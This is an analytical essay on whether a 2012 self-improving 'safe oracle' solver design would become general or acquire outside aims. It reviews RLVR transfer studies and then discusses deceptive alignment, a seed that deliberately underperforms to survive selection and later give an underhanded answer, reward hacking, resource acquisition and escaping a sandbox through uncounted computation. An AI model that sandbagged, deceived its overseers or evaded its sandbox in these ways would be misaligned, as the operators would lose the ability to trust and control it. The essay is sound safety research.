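Li and colleagues set three levels of difficulty, aiming for the untrained model to succeed on 70–90% of easy problems, 40–70% of medium ones and 10–40% of hard ones. Round-trip problems had 10 to 20 cities at the easy level and 35 to 45 at the hard one. The model went through the levels from easy to hard three times, with 5,000 new problems each time. The test problems were harder still, with 45 to 55 cities.

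The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows the share of valid answers and the average quality of all answers, counting invalid ones as zero.

| Group | Valid before | Valid after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 11.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 27.8% |
| Scheduling | 40.0% | 85.0% | 19.8% | 43.5% |
| Partition | 67.0% | 99.0% | 34.0% | 53.8% |
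| Selection | 26.7% | 93.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% |
| Planning | 3.5% | 98.2% | 1.0% | 28.9% |
| Overall | 29.6% | 93.1% | 14.6% | 46.6% |

The trained model beat GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 62.1% and 36.2%. (*Forge*'s abstract lists 29.6% and 14.6% for GPT-4o, but those are the untrained Qwen model's scores.) It gave valid answers slightly more often than OpenAI's o3, at 91.5%, but o3's quality score was far higher, at 76.9%.

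Dividing quality by the share of valid answers gives the average quality of a valid answer, which was 49% of the yardstick before training and 50% afterwards. Valid answers became much better only in the selection group. In the other groups, nearly all the gain came from the model giving valid answers more often. A version of the model trained only on round trips gave a valid trip every time, which only requires listing every city once. Its average quality was 29%, so a typical trip was more than three times as long as the yardstick's. The introduction to *Forge* calls a route that long "functionally useless".

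The graded reward helped. A version rewarded only for validity produced easy valid answers, a mild case of reward hacking, and its quality reached just 17.8%.

### What the practice did for other tasks

Li and colleagues then tested the model on five benchmarks that had nothing to do with the ten problems. KOR-Bench tests logic, MATH500 and OlympiadBench test mathematics, GPQA-Diamond asks graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. *Forge* compares several kinds of training:

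| Training | Logic | MATH500 | Olympiad | Science | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 72.4 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 73.5 | 50.4 |
| Ten NP-hard problems | 44.1 | 74.6 | 32.1 | 37.4 | 79.6 | 53.6 |
| Mathematics only | 45.9 | 77.4 | 31.8 | 33.8 | 80.5 | 53.9 |
| Both | 46.6 | 75.0 | 31.2 | 38.9 | 79.3 | 54.2 |
| Imitating good solutions | 30.1 | 66.2 | 21.4 | 18.7 | 55.8 | 38.4 |

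Some skill did spread, since every score rose after training on the ten problems. But validity had more than tripled on the training problems, while the average on the outside benchmarks rose by only 3.2 points. Some of the individual gains are small enough to be chance. The 4.1-point gain on the science benchmark, for example, is eight more right answers out of 198. Training on mathematics alone raised the average slightly more than training on the ten problems did, so NP-hard problems don't seem especially useful for making a model more general.

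The largest gain, 6.1 points, was in following instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that practice with constraints taught the model to follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that the reward included a full point for layout, and IFEval mostly tests requirements of that kind, such as a length limit or a word that must appear. Almost any RLVR improved instruction-following, by 7.0 points after training on mathematics alone, 4.8 with the validity-only reward, and 4.4 to 5.8 when the model practised only round trips.

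Training on more kinds of problems raised the outside average only slightly, although *Forge* also claims that variety drives the spread of skill. The average was 52.9 after training on round trips alone, 53.0 with three problems, 52.9 with five, 53.1 with seven, and 53.6 with all ten, so the other nine problems added at most 0.7. The amount a model learned doesn't predict the spread well either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which had already practised long reasoning, reached only 32.3% valid answers after the same kind of training, but its outside average rose by 4.6 points. If that gain came from skill at the ten problems, a model that learned less should have gained less.

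Li and colleagues had the same model copy 10,000 good solutions written by a much larger one. Its valid answers were better than the RLVR model's, at about 76% of the yardstick's quality, but its outside average fell by 12 points. They attribute the drop to a lack of exploration, since imitation teaches fixed patterns while RLVR makes the model try things. That may be right, but the imitation run's learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was 25 times as high as the RLVR run's. Larger changes to the weights could by themselves have erased some of what the model knew.

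All of this concerns one family of small models. *Forge* reports a similar gain, from 59.8 to 63.1, for a model twice the size, although it still states in its limitations section that nobody had trained a model of that size.

### Four hundred kinds of problem

Ten kinds of problem may be too few to show what variety can do. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) uses 400, ranging from sorting and Sudoku to integration and finding a path through every point of a network. Each kind has a hand-built "environment", a program that generates problems at any level of difficulty and checks the answers. The model must solve the problems without running code. When it gets at least 90% right at the current top level, the environment adds a harder level, so few problems are so easy or so hard that every attempt earns the same reward.

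In one experiment, researchers started with a model of 1.5 billion weights that others had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. That earlier training used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on 136,000 problems and continued until progress stalled. Training the model for another 1,100 GPU-hours on 400 environments with checkable problems raised its average on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the old problems instead raised it by 0.49 points and took 3,600 GPU-hours.

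The old problems were a weak baseline, because the model had little left to learn from them. In a fairer comparison, with a fresh model and equal training, training on the 400 environments gave scores about two points higher than training on a large set of mathematics problems. This is still notable, since several of the benchmarks test mathematics.

Zeng and colleagues also set aside 50 environments and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Every model did better on the 50 as the number of training environments grew. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the weaker results with fewer environments. This is better evidence that variety helps than *Forge* provides, and it supports jacobt's wish for a wide training set. But the 50 environments and the six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, programming and logic, all have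 checkable answers.

Skill can also transfer between kinds of problem that look quite different. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on algorithmic puzzles, and its algebra score rose from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. The puzzles probably taught it to work step by step and present an answer the checker could read, which let it use geometry it already knew, rather than teaching it new geometry. Training on one kind of problem sometimes lowered scores on another, as when practice on algebra lowered the score on a set of visual puzzles by 2.3 points.

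In their last test, they trained two models of similar size, Qwen and Meta's Llama, on the same families of algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. Before training, the two scored within four points of each other on MATH, a standard benchmark. Qwen's score then rose by 9.7 points and Llama's by 1.1, even though Llama trained for longer. How much a model gains therefore depends heavily on something it acquired before RLVR began.

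### Problems a model sets for itself

In all these experiments, people chose what the model practised. In 2025 Zhao, Wu and colleagues removed that step in *Absolute Zero*, where one model both sets and solves the problems. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever of the three is hidden. It predicts the output, finds an input that would produce the output, or writes the program from examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers by running the code.

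The model also earns a reward for each problem it sets. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the problem. Otherwise, it is one minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a problem solved one time in four earns 0.75. This steers the model towards problems just within its reach, as the adjustable levels do in RLVE.

Practice on these programming problems, none of which were written by a person, raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general Qwen model and 15.2 points for one specialised in code. This is the closest that published work has come to the self-sustaining practice jacobt hoped for, and it goes further than his design in one respect, because his training set never changes. But "zero" refers only to the practice problems, since both models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal of mathematics.

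A model that sets its own problems also needs a reliable way to check the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, a code interpreter does the checking, so the problems are limited to those that running a program can settle. Zeng and colleagues had leading language models write whole environments, and found that the models often produced ambiguous questions or unreliable checkers. The models were especially poor at making use of problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

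### Does RLVR add ability or only make it more reliable?

The results so far leave open whether practice gives a model new abilities or helps it use old ones. Yue and colleagues made the case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They relied on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

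pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time on a single attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better on the first attempt, but their base models caught up as the number of attempts grew and often overtook them.

A made-up example with two problems shows how both can happen. Suppose a model solves the first problem 20% of the time and the second 1% of the time, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. The average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%, because the model now never solves the second problem. RLVR has sharpened the model by making it produce a common solution more reliably while losing a rare one.

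*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the learning rule. Every attempt fails on the problems that most need a new way of reasoning, so there is nothing to reinforce.

Large values of k can make the starting model look better than it is, though. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Programming tasks avoid this problem, since a program won't pass a thorough set of tests by luck.

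The main early reply was *ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia. Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of problems, and reported that it succeeded at some tasks the original model failed however many times it tried. Zeng and colleagues started from a later model from the same project.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks which problems a model can solve as RLVR proceeds. Some problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some on a benchmark outside the training set, while others stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even though the model has learned to solve new ones. When RLVR updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting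 model's.

This evidence alone is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the model solved problems it could not have solved before. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so a fresh set of 256 attempts would solve some of the failed problems without any training. Training can be credited only with the problems solved beyond that number. The result from training on failed problems is more convincing because it compares totals.

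Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two sides. In their experiments with mixed problems, RLVR mostly improved performance on easy ones. Hard problems brought smaller gains but did more to extend the range of problems the model could solve, and long practice on them made it forget easy ones. In mathematics, which the starting models know well, this forgetting can hide the gains. The gains are easier to see on unfamiliar puzzles, where there is little to forget. This would explain why Yue and colleagues, who mostly tested familiar subjects, found that the range shrank, while *ProRL* found that it grew.

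They also found that RLVR leaves a model's internal features almost unchanged. A simple linear approximation around the original weights reproduced much of the trained model's behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly reports that, in arithmetic, RLVR changed which answers the model produced but not how it represented its own errors internally.

On balance, RLVR as people usually run it mostly makes existing ability more reliable, and it adds some new ability when the problems are unfamiliar and matched to the model's level. Reliability is more valuable than the term "sharpening" suggests, especially on tasks with no checker. If a program can test answers, a user can generate 256 of them and keep one that passes. A lawyer who asks for a contract can't easily do that, so she needs the first answer to be good.

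### Tasks without a checker

General capability includes tasks such as drafting that contract, and scores on benchmarks with answer keys are weak evidence of skill at them. The most careful recent test is in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026). They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no previous training as an assistant, on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on mathematics with a checker, and others on open-ended conversation, where a second model trained on human preferences scored each reply. The training procedure was otherwise the same.

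| Training | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, with a preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved the base model's conversation, but a language model judged the conversations, and the base model was easy to improve on because it had only been trained to continue text. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer the question and then stop. The gain also levelled off far below what training on conversation achieved. General-Reasoner, a published model trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, was no better at conversation than the copy trained on mathematics.

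More surprisingly, practice at conversation improved mathematics and programming almost as much as practice at mathematics did, although nobody told the model whether any answer was correct. The copy trained on mathematics still led by 2.6 points on the hardest competition problems and by 4.7 points on MBPP, a second programming benchmark. Yin and colleagues suggest that the preference model may have learned to recognise sound reasoning. Both kinds of practice may instead have drawn out ability that the base model already had, a reading that fits the dispute over sharpening. Either way, much of the benefit usually credited to checkable problems doesn't depend on having the answers checked.

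Researchers have also tried to extend RLVR-style training to open-ended tasks. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns summarising and creative writing into an identification game whose outcome a program can check, and reports gains on both. Wang and colleagues use questions with reference answers, and reward reasoning that makes the model assign the reference answer a higher probability. This removes the need for a checker, but someone still has to supply the answers. Such methods widen the set of tasks a model can practise, which is different from skill spreading to tasks it never practised.

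### Learning from checkable problems alone

Every language model in these experiments was trained on a wide range of text before its practice began. The best-known system that learned without such text is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, using only the rules of the game and the results. It became stronger than the best existing programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

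DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the network that mastered Go couldn't play chess. This counts against the idea that great skill at a checkable task automatically becomes general. But each network could only take in a board position and return moves and a forecast of the result, so it had no way to attempt other kinds of task. A model that works in text can at least attempt any task, and AlphaZero doesn't show that such a model trained on 400 kinds of problem would be equally narrow.

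The leading models of 2026 can't settle the question. Their developers combine training on a wide range of text, imitation, RLVR and training on human preferences, and they change the data and the amount of computing from one generation to the next. If a new model drafts better contracts than its predecessor, any of these may be the reason. Even a perfect comparison of one model before and after RLVR would show only what RLVR adds to a model already trained on a wide range of text. To learn what checkable problems can do alone, researchers would need a model trained only on those problems.

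Nguyen and colleagues made a very small comparison of this kind using pictures of handwritten digits. They taught one network to recognise digits from examples in which some digits were much rarer than others, then trained it further with a reward for each correct answer. They gave the same rewards to a second network that started with random weights. The share of pictures that a network could get right at least once in several attempts shrank for the first network, even when the reward training covered all digits equally, but not for the second. So earlier learning can hold a model back as well as help it. But a random guess at a digit is right one time in ten, so even an untrained network earns some rewards from the start.

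A language model that chooses at random among 50,000 possible tokens will produce a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10^23 attempts. So an untrained network would need to start with tiny problems that have tiny answers, such as formulas with three true-or-false variables, where a random guess succeeds at least one time in eight whenever a solution exists. Training could then move to harder levels, as in RLVE, and later add more kinds of problem.

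The practised network wouldn't know any English, so researchers should test how quickly it learns the language rather than how well it handles contracts. They could give it and an untrained network of the same design the same modest amount of text, then compare how well each predicts new passages or answers questions. They should also include a third network trained on text from the start, using as much computing as the practised one. If the practised network learned language much faster than the untrained one, checkable problems would have taught it something general. If it learned no faster, the spread of skill in today's models would appear to come from the text they were trained on.

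### The test case: a seed that is already broad

If the 2012 design used a language model as its seed, it would begin with much of the general capability that jacobt hoped it would develop. Practice on satisfiability, scheduling and proof search would probably bring large gains on those families of problem. On other checkable tasks, the evidence suggests gains of a few points, or more where the seed has knowledge that it doesn't yet use well. Open-ended work might improve too, though less than if the operators trained the model for it directly. These experiments give no reason to think that practice on three families of problem would turn a modest model into a general intelligence.

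The loop might even narrow its seed's abilities. Its score covers only the three families, so a version can lose its knowledge of law or medicine without scoring lower. The 2012 design lacks the small penalty for drifting away from the original model that the RLVR run in *Forge* included. Its length penalty discourages large changes to the weights, which may incidentally protect some knowledge outside the three families. But that penalty applies only to what a new version adds, so it doesn't discourage deleting knowledge.

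There is much less evidence about a seed like the one jacobt had in mind, which people would write by hand and would not train on any text. AlphaZero shows that such a program can become superhuman at what it practises, but nobody has shown that the skill would spread to tasks without a checker.

To find out whether their solver is becoming more general, operators could compare it with the original seed on tasks that no program can grade, using judges who don't know which version wrote each answer. They should also train a second copy of the seed for the same length of time on a single family of trivial problems. If that copy improves just as much, the gain comes from learning to present answers and owes little to skill at hard problems.

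## How a solver scored only on its answers could acquire outside aims

A solver with broad abilities might still only answer the problems people give it. To escape, it would need a tendency to act on the world beyond those problems, and jacobt argued that his scoring rule leaves no way for one to develop. He considered the danger that people might ask for software and receive a program that meets the specification but has a hidden flaw, which later causes it to break into computers on the internet and put them to work for the solver. In *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, he says he doesn't think this at all likely, because the system is extremely short-sighted.

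### Why a sacrifice never pays

The loop compares each new version with the current one on the training problems and keeps it only if it scores higher now. A version that devoted part of its effort to gaining computers for later use would have less left for the training problems, so it would lose the comparison. jacobt applies the same reasoning to the methods a solver uses to find new versions, since the loop evaluates those methods only by their immediate gains. He therefore warns against treating the score as a utility function, a quantity that the system tries to maximize over time by any available means.

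*MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing reward hacking in AI agents, defines this kind of short-sightedness formally. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, the later terms are the rewards that follow, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Myopic training looks for the action that maximizes r₀ alone. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 in each of ten rounds, while a devious one scores 0.8 in the first round but captures enough computers to score 0.99 in the other nine. With γ close to 1, the devious course earns about 9.7 in total and the honest one about 9.0, so ordinary training favours the devious course. Myopic training compares only 0.8 with 0.9 and favours the honest answer.

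jacobt also asks the reader to imagine being the solver. You are in a locked room with a series of problems, and each good answer brings a reward that you value for its own sake, such as ten lives saved and a year of happiness. One of the problems is to write a program that will solve the others better than you do. Your reward for it depends on an immediate test, you die after the last problem, and nothing your successor does later affects you. You have no reason to hide anything in the program, or to slip something into your other answers that would help it.

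One commenter added an argument about how the solver learns. In the commenter's analogy, a medieval peasant must chop more wood each day than his neighbours or be executed. He also has a computer, but no manual. An expert could use it to rob a bank and buy his freedom, but the peasant's first clumsy experiments would produce no wood, so he would never learn enough to make the computer useful. Escaping from a sealed machine also takes many skills, and the 2012 design rewards none of the simple ones a solver would have to learn first. This is the most convincing part of the case, because it holds whatever the solver is trying to achieve.

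### Equal scores, different aims

Another commenter asked whether the person in the room also cares about future rewards. If so, she might give up one unit of reward now for a 10% chance of a hundred later, and build a successor with a hidden function that sets her free. jacobt replied that she can't be set free, because she dies before her successor starts work. He added that she doesn't regard the successor as an extension of herself, since her predecessor cared only about solving its problems and would have designed her to be the same. He admitted that this seems circular, but thought the chain began soundly, with programmers who cared only about creating an optimizer.

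Even if the original solver has no outside aims, its successor could acquire them. The person in the room has no reason to give her successor other aims, but she has no reason to avoid it either, because her reward depends only on how well the successor solves problems. She could also give it other aims by mistake. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is about agents that are part of the world they act on. It discusses how a self-improving agent could be sure of not changing its own goals in undesirable ways, and points out that an agent may create other optimizers as subroutines without intending to.

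The scorer is no better at telling successors apart, because it uses only a solver's answers, step count and code length. Suppose twelve staff rotas tie for the best score on a scheduling problem. One solver returns the first it finds. Another searches in an order chosen to return a rota that leaves the server room empty on Sunday night. If the two programs are equally long and fast, they get the same score. Changing the constants in the formula wouldn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on why a solver chose its answer.

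Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) describes a similar freedom in a machine that only makes predictions. If enough people trust it, its forecast that stocks will rise makes them rise. Several forecasts might therefore come true if the machine announced them, and something has to determine which one it gives. jacobt's design avoids part of this problem because a checker marks each answer against fixed criteria before anyone acts on it. It would lose that protection if the operators marked forecasts against data recorded after people had read the forecasts.

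Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the usual terms for the general problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training selects a model by some measure, and the model may itself be an optimizer, meaning that it searches among possible plans or outputs for those that rate highly on its own objective. This objective can differ from the measure used to select the model. In one particularly worrying case, called deceptive alignment, the model pursues the training objective only as a means to something else. Demski adds in *Partial Agency* that such an optimizer could give short-sighted answers throughout training even though its values are less short-sighted.

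jacobt's argument doesn't cover this case. It shows that the loop won't prefer a version that gives up score now for the sake of something later. It doesn't show that a version with a high score has no aims beyond its problems, because such aims need not cost any score until there is a chance to act on them.

### A seed that already has aims

The most direct source of an outside aim is the first solver, as in the comment that imagined a crude brain simulation bent on taking over the world. A participant in the discussion of jacobt's earlier, shorter version described how an intelligent seed could get through the tests. It deliberately solves the training problems badly. When its task is to produce a better solver, it returns a tidied copy of itself, instructed to do slightly less badly. If the seed could score 0.9 but starts at 0.5, and each copy gains 0.01, the loop accepts forty replacements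 in a row. The operators see steady progress, while each copy passes on the original aim. Once the operators trust the solver enough to give it a real-world problem, it returns an underhanded answer.

This seed gives up a lot of score at the beginning and survives. The loop replaces it only if a better-scoring rival appears, and in the 2012 design nearly all the rivals come from the solver itself, so it largely controls which alternatives are tested. In nature, by contrast, mutations occur regardless of what the animal is trying to do, and in RLVR a fixed training program changes the weights. People can also submit improvements, which provides some protection. If a programmer submitted a solver that scored 0.7, it would replace one that was deliberately scoring only 0.55.

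jacobt agreed that nobody should put such a seed into the framework, and wanted programmers to write the first solver in good faith. That may be good advice, but the scoring rule can't make up for a bad choice.

### What evolution selected for

Commenters also compared the loop to evolution, which rewards only immediate success. One wrote that no ape became leader of its tribe because its descendants would be able to do calculus in half a million years. Brains developed in small steps that each helped at the time, and in one species those steps led to general intelligence. Another commenter pointed out that some people try to maximize the number of souls in heaven, although nothing ever gave them a cue that anything existed outside their world.

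Animals have inner aims of this kind because they can't count their eventual descendants when they decide what to eat. They rely instead on quicker signals such as hunger, pain and sweetness. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on Gwern's website, describes many systems as two nested levels of optimization. The outer level, such as reproduction for animals or bankruptcy for firms, is slow but measures what matters. It shapes an inner level that learns much faster but may be misguided. For example, a taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, but it now leads many people to drink too much lemonade.

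jacobt accepted that something similar might happen in his loop. He called it "goal drift": a program might have some other goal that nevertheless made it good at optimization. He didn't know how likely this was, but he thought that simply solving the problems was a less complicated goal that would work just as well.

The comparison with evolution has two weaknesses. Animals must find food and mates and avoid predators to reproduce, so aims about the physical world were useful to them from the start. A satisfiability solver's score depends on formulas, and the quick signals that help it will probably also be about formulas. Evolution also keeps some useless traits by chance, while the loop accepts only strict improvements, as one commenter noted. The loop can still accept a useless trait if it comes with a useful one. If a new version has a better search method that raises the score by 0.02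 and an unrelated habit that lowers it by 0.001, the loop accepts both.

Evolution is good evidence that selection for immediate results can produce minds that plan far ahead, but much weaker evidence that a solver trained on abstract problems would come to pursue goals outside those problems.

### One planner or fifty routines

The length penalty makes general methods more likely, as jacobt wanted. A commenter warned that it could also favour a program that models mathematics, its available computing resources and the other programs it runs, and has a general ability to pursue goals. Such a program may be shorter than a large collection of special behaviours.

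The printed formula shows how strong this preference can be. Suppose there are 1,000 training problems of fifty kinds. A solver with a separate 100-byte routine for each kind is 5,000 bytes long, which lowers its score by 0.5 per problem. If it averages 0.9 before this penalty, its final score is 0.4. A general planner of 2,000 bytes loses only 0.2, so even if it is slower and averages 0.8 before the penalty, its final score is 0.6.

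A planner needs a goal, but the goal could simply be an answer that passes the checker. jacobt's post describes a more worrying possibility, in which a fault in the interpreter makes it record too high a score after a certain pattern of memory accesses. A solver that found the pattern would keep it, which would be useless but fairly harmless. But jacobt noticed that a rule such as "do whatever makes this variable in the machine large" might be shorter than a complicated list of memory accesses, and so score higher. That rule is an aim about the machine rather than the problems. In the worst case he could imagine, the only way to raise the variable would be to get onto the internet and do harm there. He thought this unlikely, since a program that could reach the internet could probably just overwrite its score.

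It may be hard to tell from the outside whether a solver is pursuing such an aim or has merely kept a pattern that happened to work. *Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between selection and foresight, points out that when something seems suspiciously well arranged against people, they often overestimate how much design was involved.

A short program can take a long time to run, so the penalty on steps might counteract the danger. In *Open question*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a simplified version of this question: whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a program with its own goals that performs well only because doing so serves them. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations, and its size measures how much computation it does. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit couldn't be a daemon. If a daemon has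 to work out whether to answer well, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and always answer well. This is hard to prove, because the useful computation and the daemon's reasoning may be so entangled that no efficient method can separate them.

Hubinger explains in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) why a preference for short programs is risky. Many short programs are powerful optimizers with simple objectives, and the shortest program that solves a hard enough task may well be one of them. Most such objectives differ from what the trainers intended, but a program with one may still perform well in training if being selected helps it achieve its objective later. It must then keep checking whether training is over, which takes time, so a strong penalty on computation might seem to eliminate such programs.

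Hubinger argues that the penalty might not be enough. Suppose the fastest way to handle a varied set of tasks is to run a learning procedure on each one, and that this procedure produces a deceptive program on at least one task. He shows how to combine the tasks into a single task whose smallest circuit also behaves deceptively. This can happen because the circuit contains the fastest search, which does not necessarily find the fastest program.

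This result depends heavily on its premises. A commenter noted that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other behaviour. The proof shows that a fault in one of the original tasks carries over to the combined task, but it doesn't show that the fault exists. Another commenter doubted that the fastest solution would involve learning, since it could contain finished methods instead. Hubinger replied that stored answers require too many resources if the tasks are varied enough, and gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function.

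jacobt's formula penalizes both length and steps, and the number of training problems determines which matters more. With 1,000 problems, one extra byte costs as much as 100 extra steps per problem. With a million problems, it costs as much as a tenth of a step. A large training set therefore moves the design closer to the case about which Christiano was hopeful, though Hubinger's objection would still apply to any programs that the solver finds and runs while working on a problem.

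### What the true score costs

The commenter who described the deceptive seed also gave a reply that applies to a seed that isn't deceptive. The score that determines whether a replacement survives takes too much computation for the solver to calculate, so something else must guide the solver.

With 1,000 training problems of up to a million steps each, scoring one slow candidate takes 10^9 steps, a thousand times the solver's starting budget of a million. Even a quick candidate that needs 10,000 steps per problem takes 10^7 steps to score, ten times the starting budget. The budget doubles after each failure, so after ten failures it is about 10^9 steps, enough to score one slow candidate, and after twenty it is enough for about a thousand. But each success resets it to a million. A solver that improves quickly therefore spends nearly all its time unable to score even one candidate in full.

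A solver that writes new solvers could test each candidate on a small sample of the problems, or use indirect signs, such as whether the new code avoids repeated work. One commenter compared this to chess. The goal is checkmate, but a program that can't search to the end of the game might instead try to have more pieces than its opponent seven half-moves from now. With limited computation, it wins more games this way than by trying to calculate the result directly. The solver needs similar substitutes, which are inner aims in a modest sense because they guide its search but differ from its score.

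In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski describes how a search changes as testing candidates takes more resources. A selection process produces many candidates, measures each one and returns the best. A control process, such as a guided missile, has only one attempt and must use partial information to make good choices along the way. As the resources needed to measure a candidate grow without limit, selection turns into control, because the process has to produce one candidate and try to make it good. Demski adds that the process might still have some information about the objective, such as its source code. The 2012 solver is in almost exactly this position when it looks for a replacement, since it receives the scorer's source code but lacks the resources to run it.

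Every test uses computing time, so powerful search programs also contain controllers that choose carefully what to test next. Some search methods build a model of which candidates are likely to score well, and these methods could plan their tests by searching within the model.

Not every controller has an explicit goal. A plant, for example, achieves complicated results in a complicated environment with no apparent stored target. Demski thinks such a controller might cause serious harm, though not by planning a betrayal. The true score is hard to compute, which is a strong reason to expect substitutes for it inside a solver, but many possible substitutes, like the count of chess pieces, have nothing to do with the outside world.

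### Computing power as a means to almost any end

One useful substitute, seeking more computing power, does involve the outside world. More computing power helps with nearly every hard problem, so a solver that seeks it may do better on all of them. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses this danger in a passage on AI systems meant to be used only as tools. A sufficiently sophisticated search may begin by planning how to carry out the search, including what data to gather and how to use the available computers. It could consider a plan that starts by acquiring more computers and removing the people who might interrupt it.

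Stephen Omohundro had argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with almost any goal will tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and preserve their goals, unless their designers prevent it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example: a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a single mathematical problem, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

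jacobt had a partial answer to this. In the earlier thread, he pointed out that the scorer gives every version the same amount of computation, so a solver gains nothing by seizing more machines. This holds as long as the interpreter counts every step. On a problem that takes 500,000 steps, a right answer scores 0.5. If a flaw let the solver pass the work to a process that the interpreter doesn't count, and use only 1,000 counted steps itself, it would score 0.999.

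Short-sighted scoring gives no protection here, because using the outside resources raises the solver's score immediately. Only the sandbox could stop the solver from using them, and the sandbox's strength is a separate question.

The scoring rule also doesn't limit planning within one problem. jacobt explained that "greedy" meant doing one's best on the present problem, not using a simple method that only takes the next obvious step. After twenty failures, the solver has about a trillion computing steps to write a single replacement, which could allow extensive planning. *MONA* defines myopia only between steps, and warns that very long or consequential single steps are hard to evaluate.

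### Why outside aims might never arise

None of this means that the loop selects for outside aims. An aim that doesn't help with the training problems usually lowers the score. Suppose it adds 40 bytes of code and takes 1,000 steps per problem. With 1,000 training problems, the code lowers the average score by 0.004 and the steps lower it by 0.001. A version without the aim would score 0.005 higher, so the loop would accept that version if the solver proposed it.

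Hubinger observes that most simple objectives are not the intended one, but that doesn't establish how likely a solver is to acquire an unintended one. Programs with unintended objectives may outnumber the safe ones in theory, but the loop evaluates only the few candidates that the solver writes. Most programs with unrelated aims would also score badly. To score well in service of another aim, a solver must know that its score decides whether it survives, and expect a later opportunity that makes the effort worthwhile.

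A hand-written solver for the training problems would begin with almost none of this knowledge. Its inner aims would most likely concern formulas, proofs and running time, at least until the operators added problems about the world, such as explaining records of human behaviour or finding faults in computer systems. Training would not select for outside aims, which is a good reason to think such a solver unlikely to acquire them, but this is much less than the guarantee jacobt was looking for.

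A solver without outside aims could still be part of a system that has them, since a user can ask it for a model of the world and then for a plan to achieve the user's own aims.

### The test case: aims that come with the seed

A solver built on a language model wouldn't have to develop the knowledge needed for deception through its practice on satisfiability, scheduling and proof search. Its training text already covers computers, software testing and people who hide their intentions, and it includes many discussions of AI systems that do so. This removes one of the main reasons to expect that an outside aim couldn't survive unnoticed, though it doesn't mean that the solver has one.

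If the seed had such an aim, the adjusted length penalty would help preserve it, because an aim already in the weights adds nothing to the penalty. Suppose removing it meant changing 10,000 weights, at two bytes each. At 0.1 points per byte, the penalty for the change would be 2,000 points, or 0.002 per problem in a training set of a million. If the aim never affected the training answers, removing it would not improve them to offset that penalty, and the loop would reject the safer version.

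The penalty on steps would help more. If a problem has a limit of 10,000 tokens, using 200 of them to consider whether anyone is watching adds a penalty of 0.02, so the loop would select for versions that leave this out. But the penalty would not select against a tendency that takes no extra tokens, such as preferring one of several equally good answers.

Where the loop replaces the model with specialised code that needs less compute, an outside aim is unlikely to persist, because a short satisfiability program can hardly contain an aim about anything except its formula. The risk would then be greatest in the parts that still call the model.

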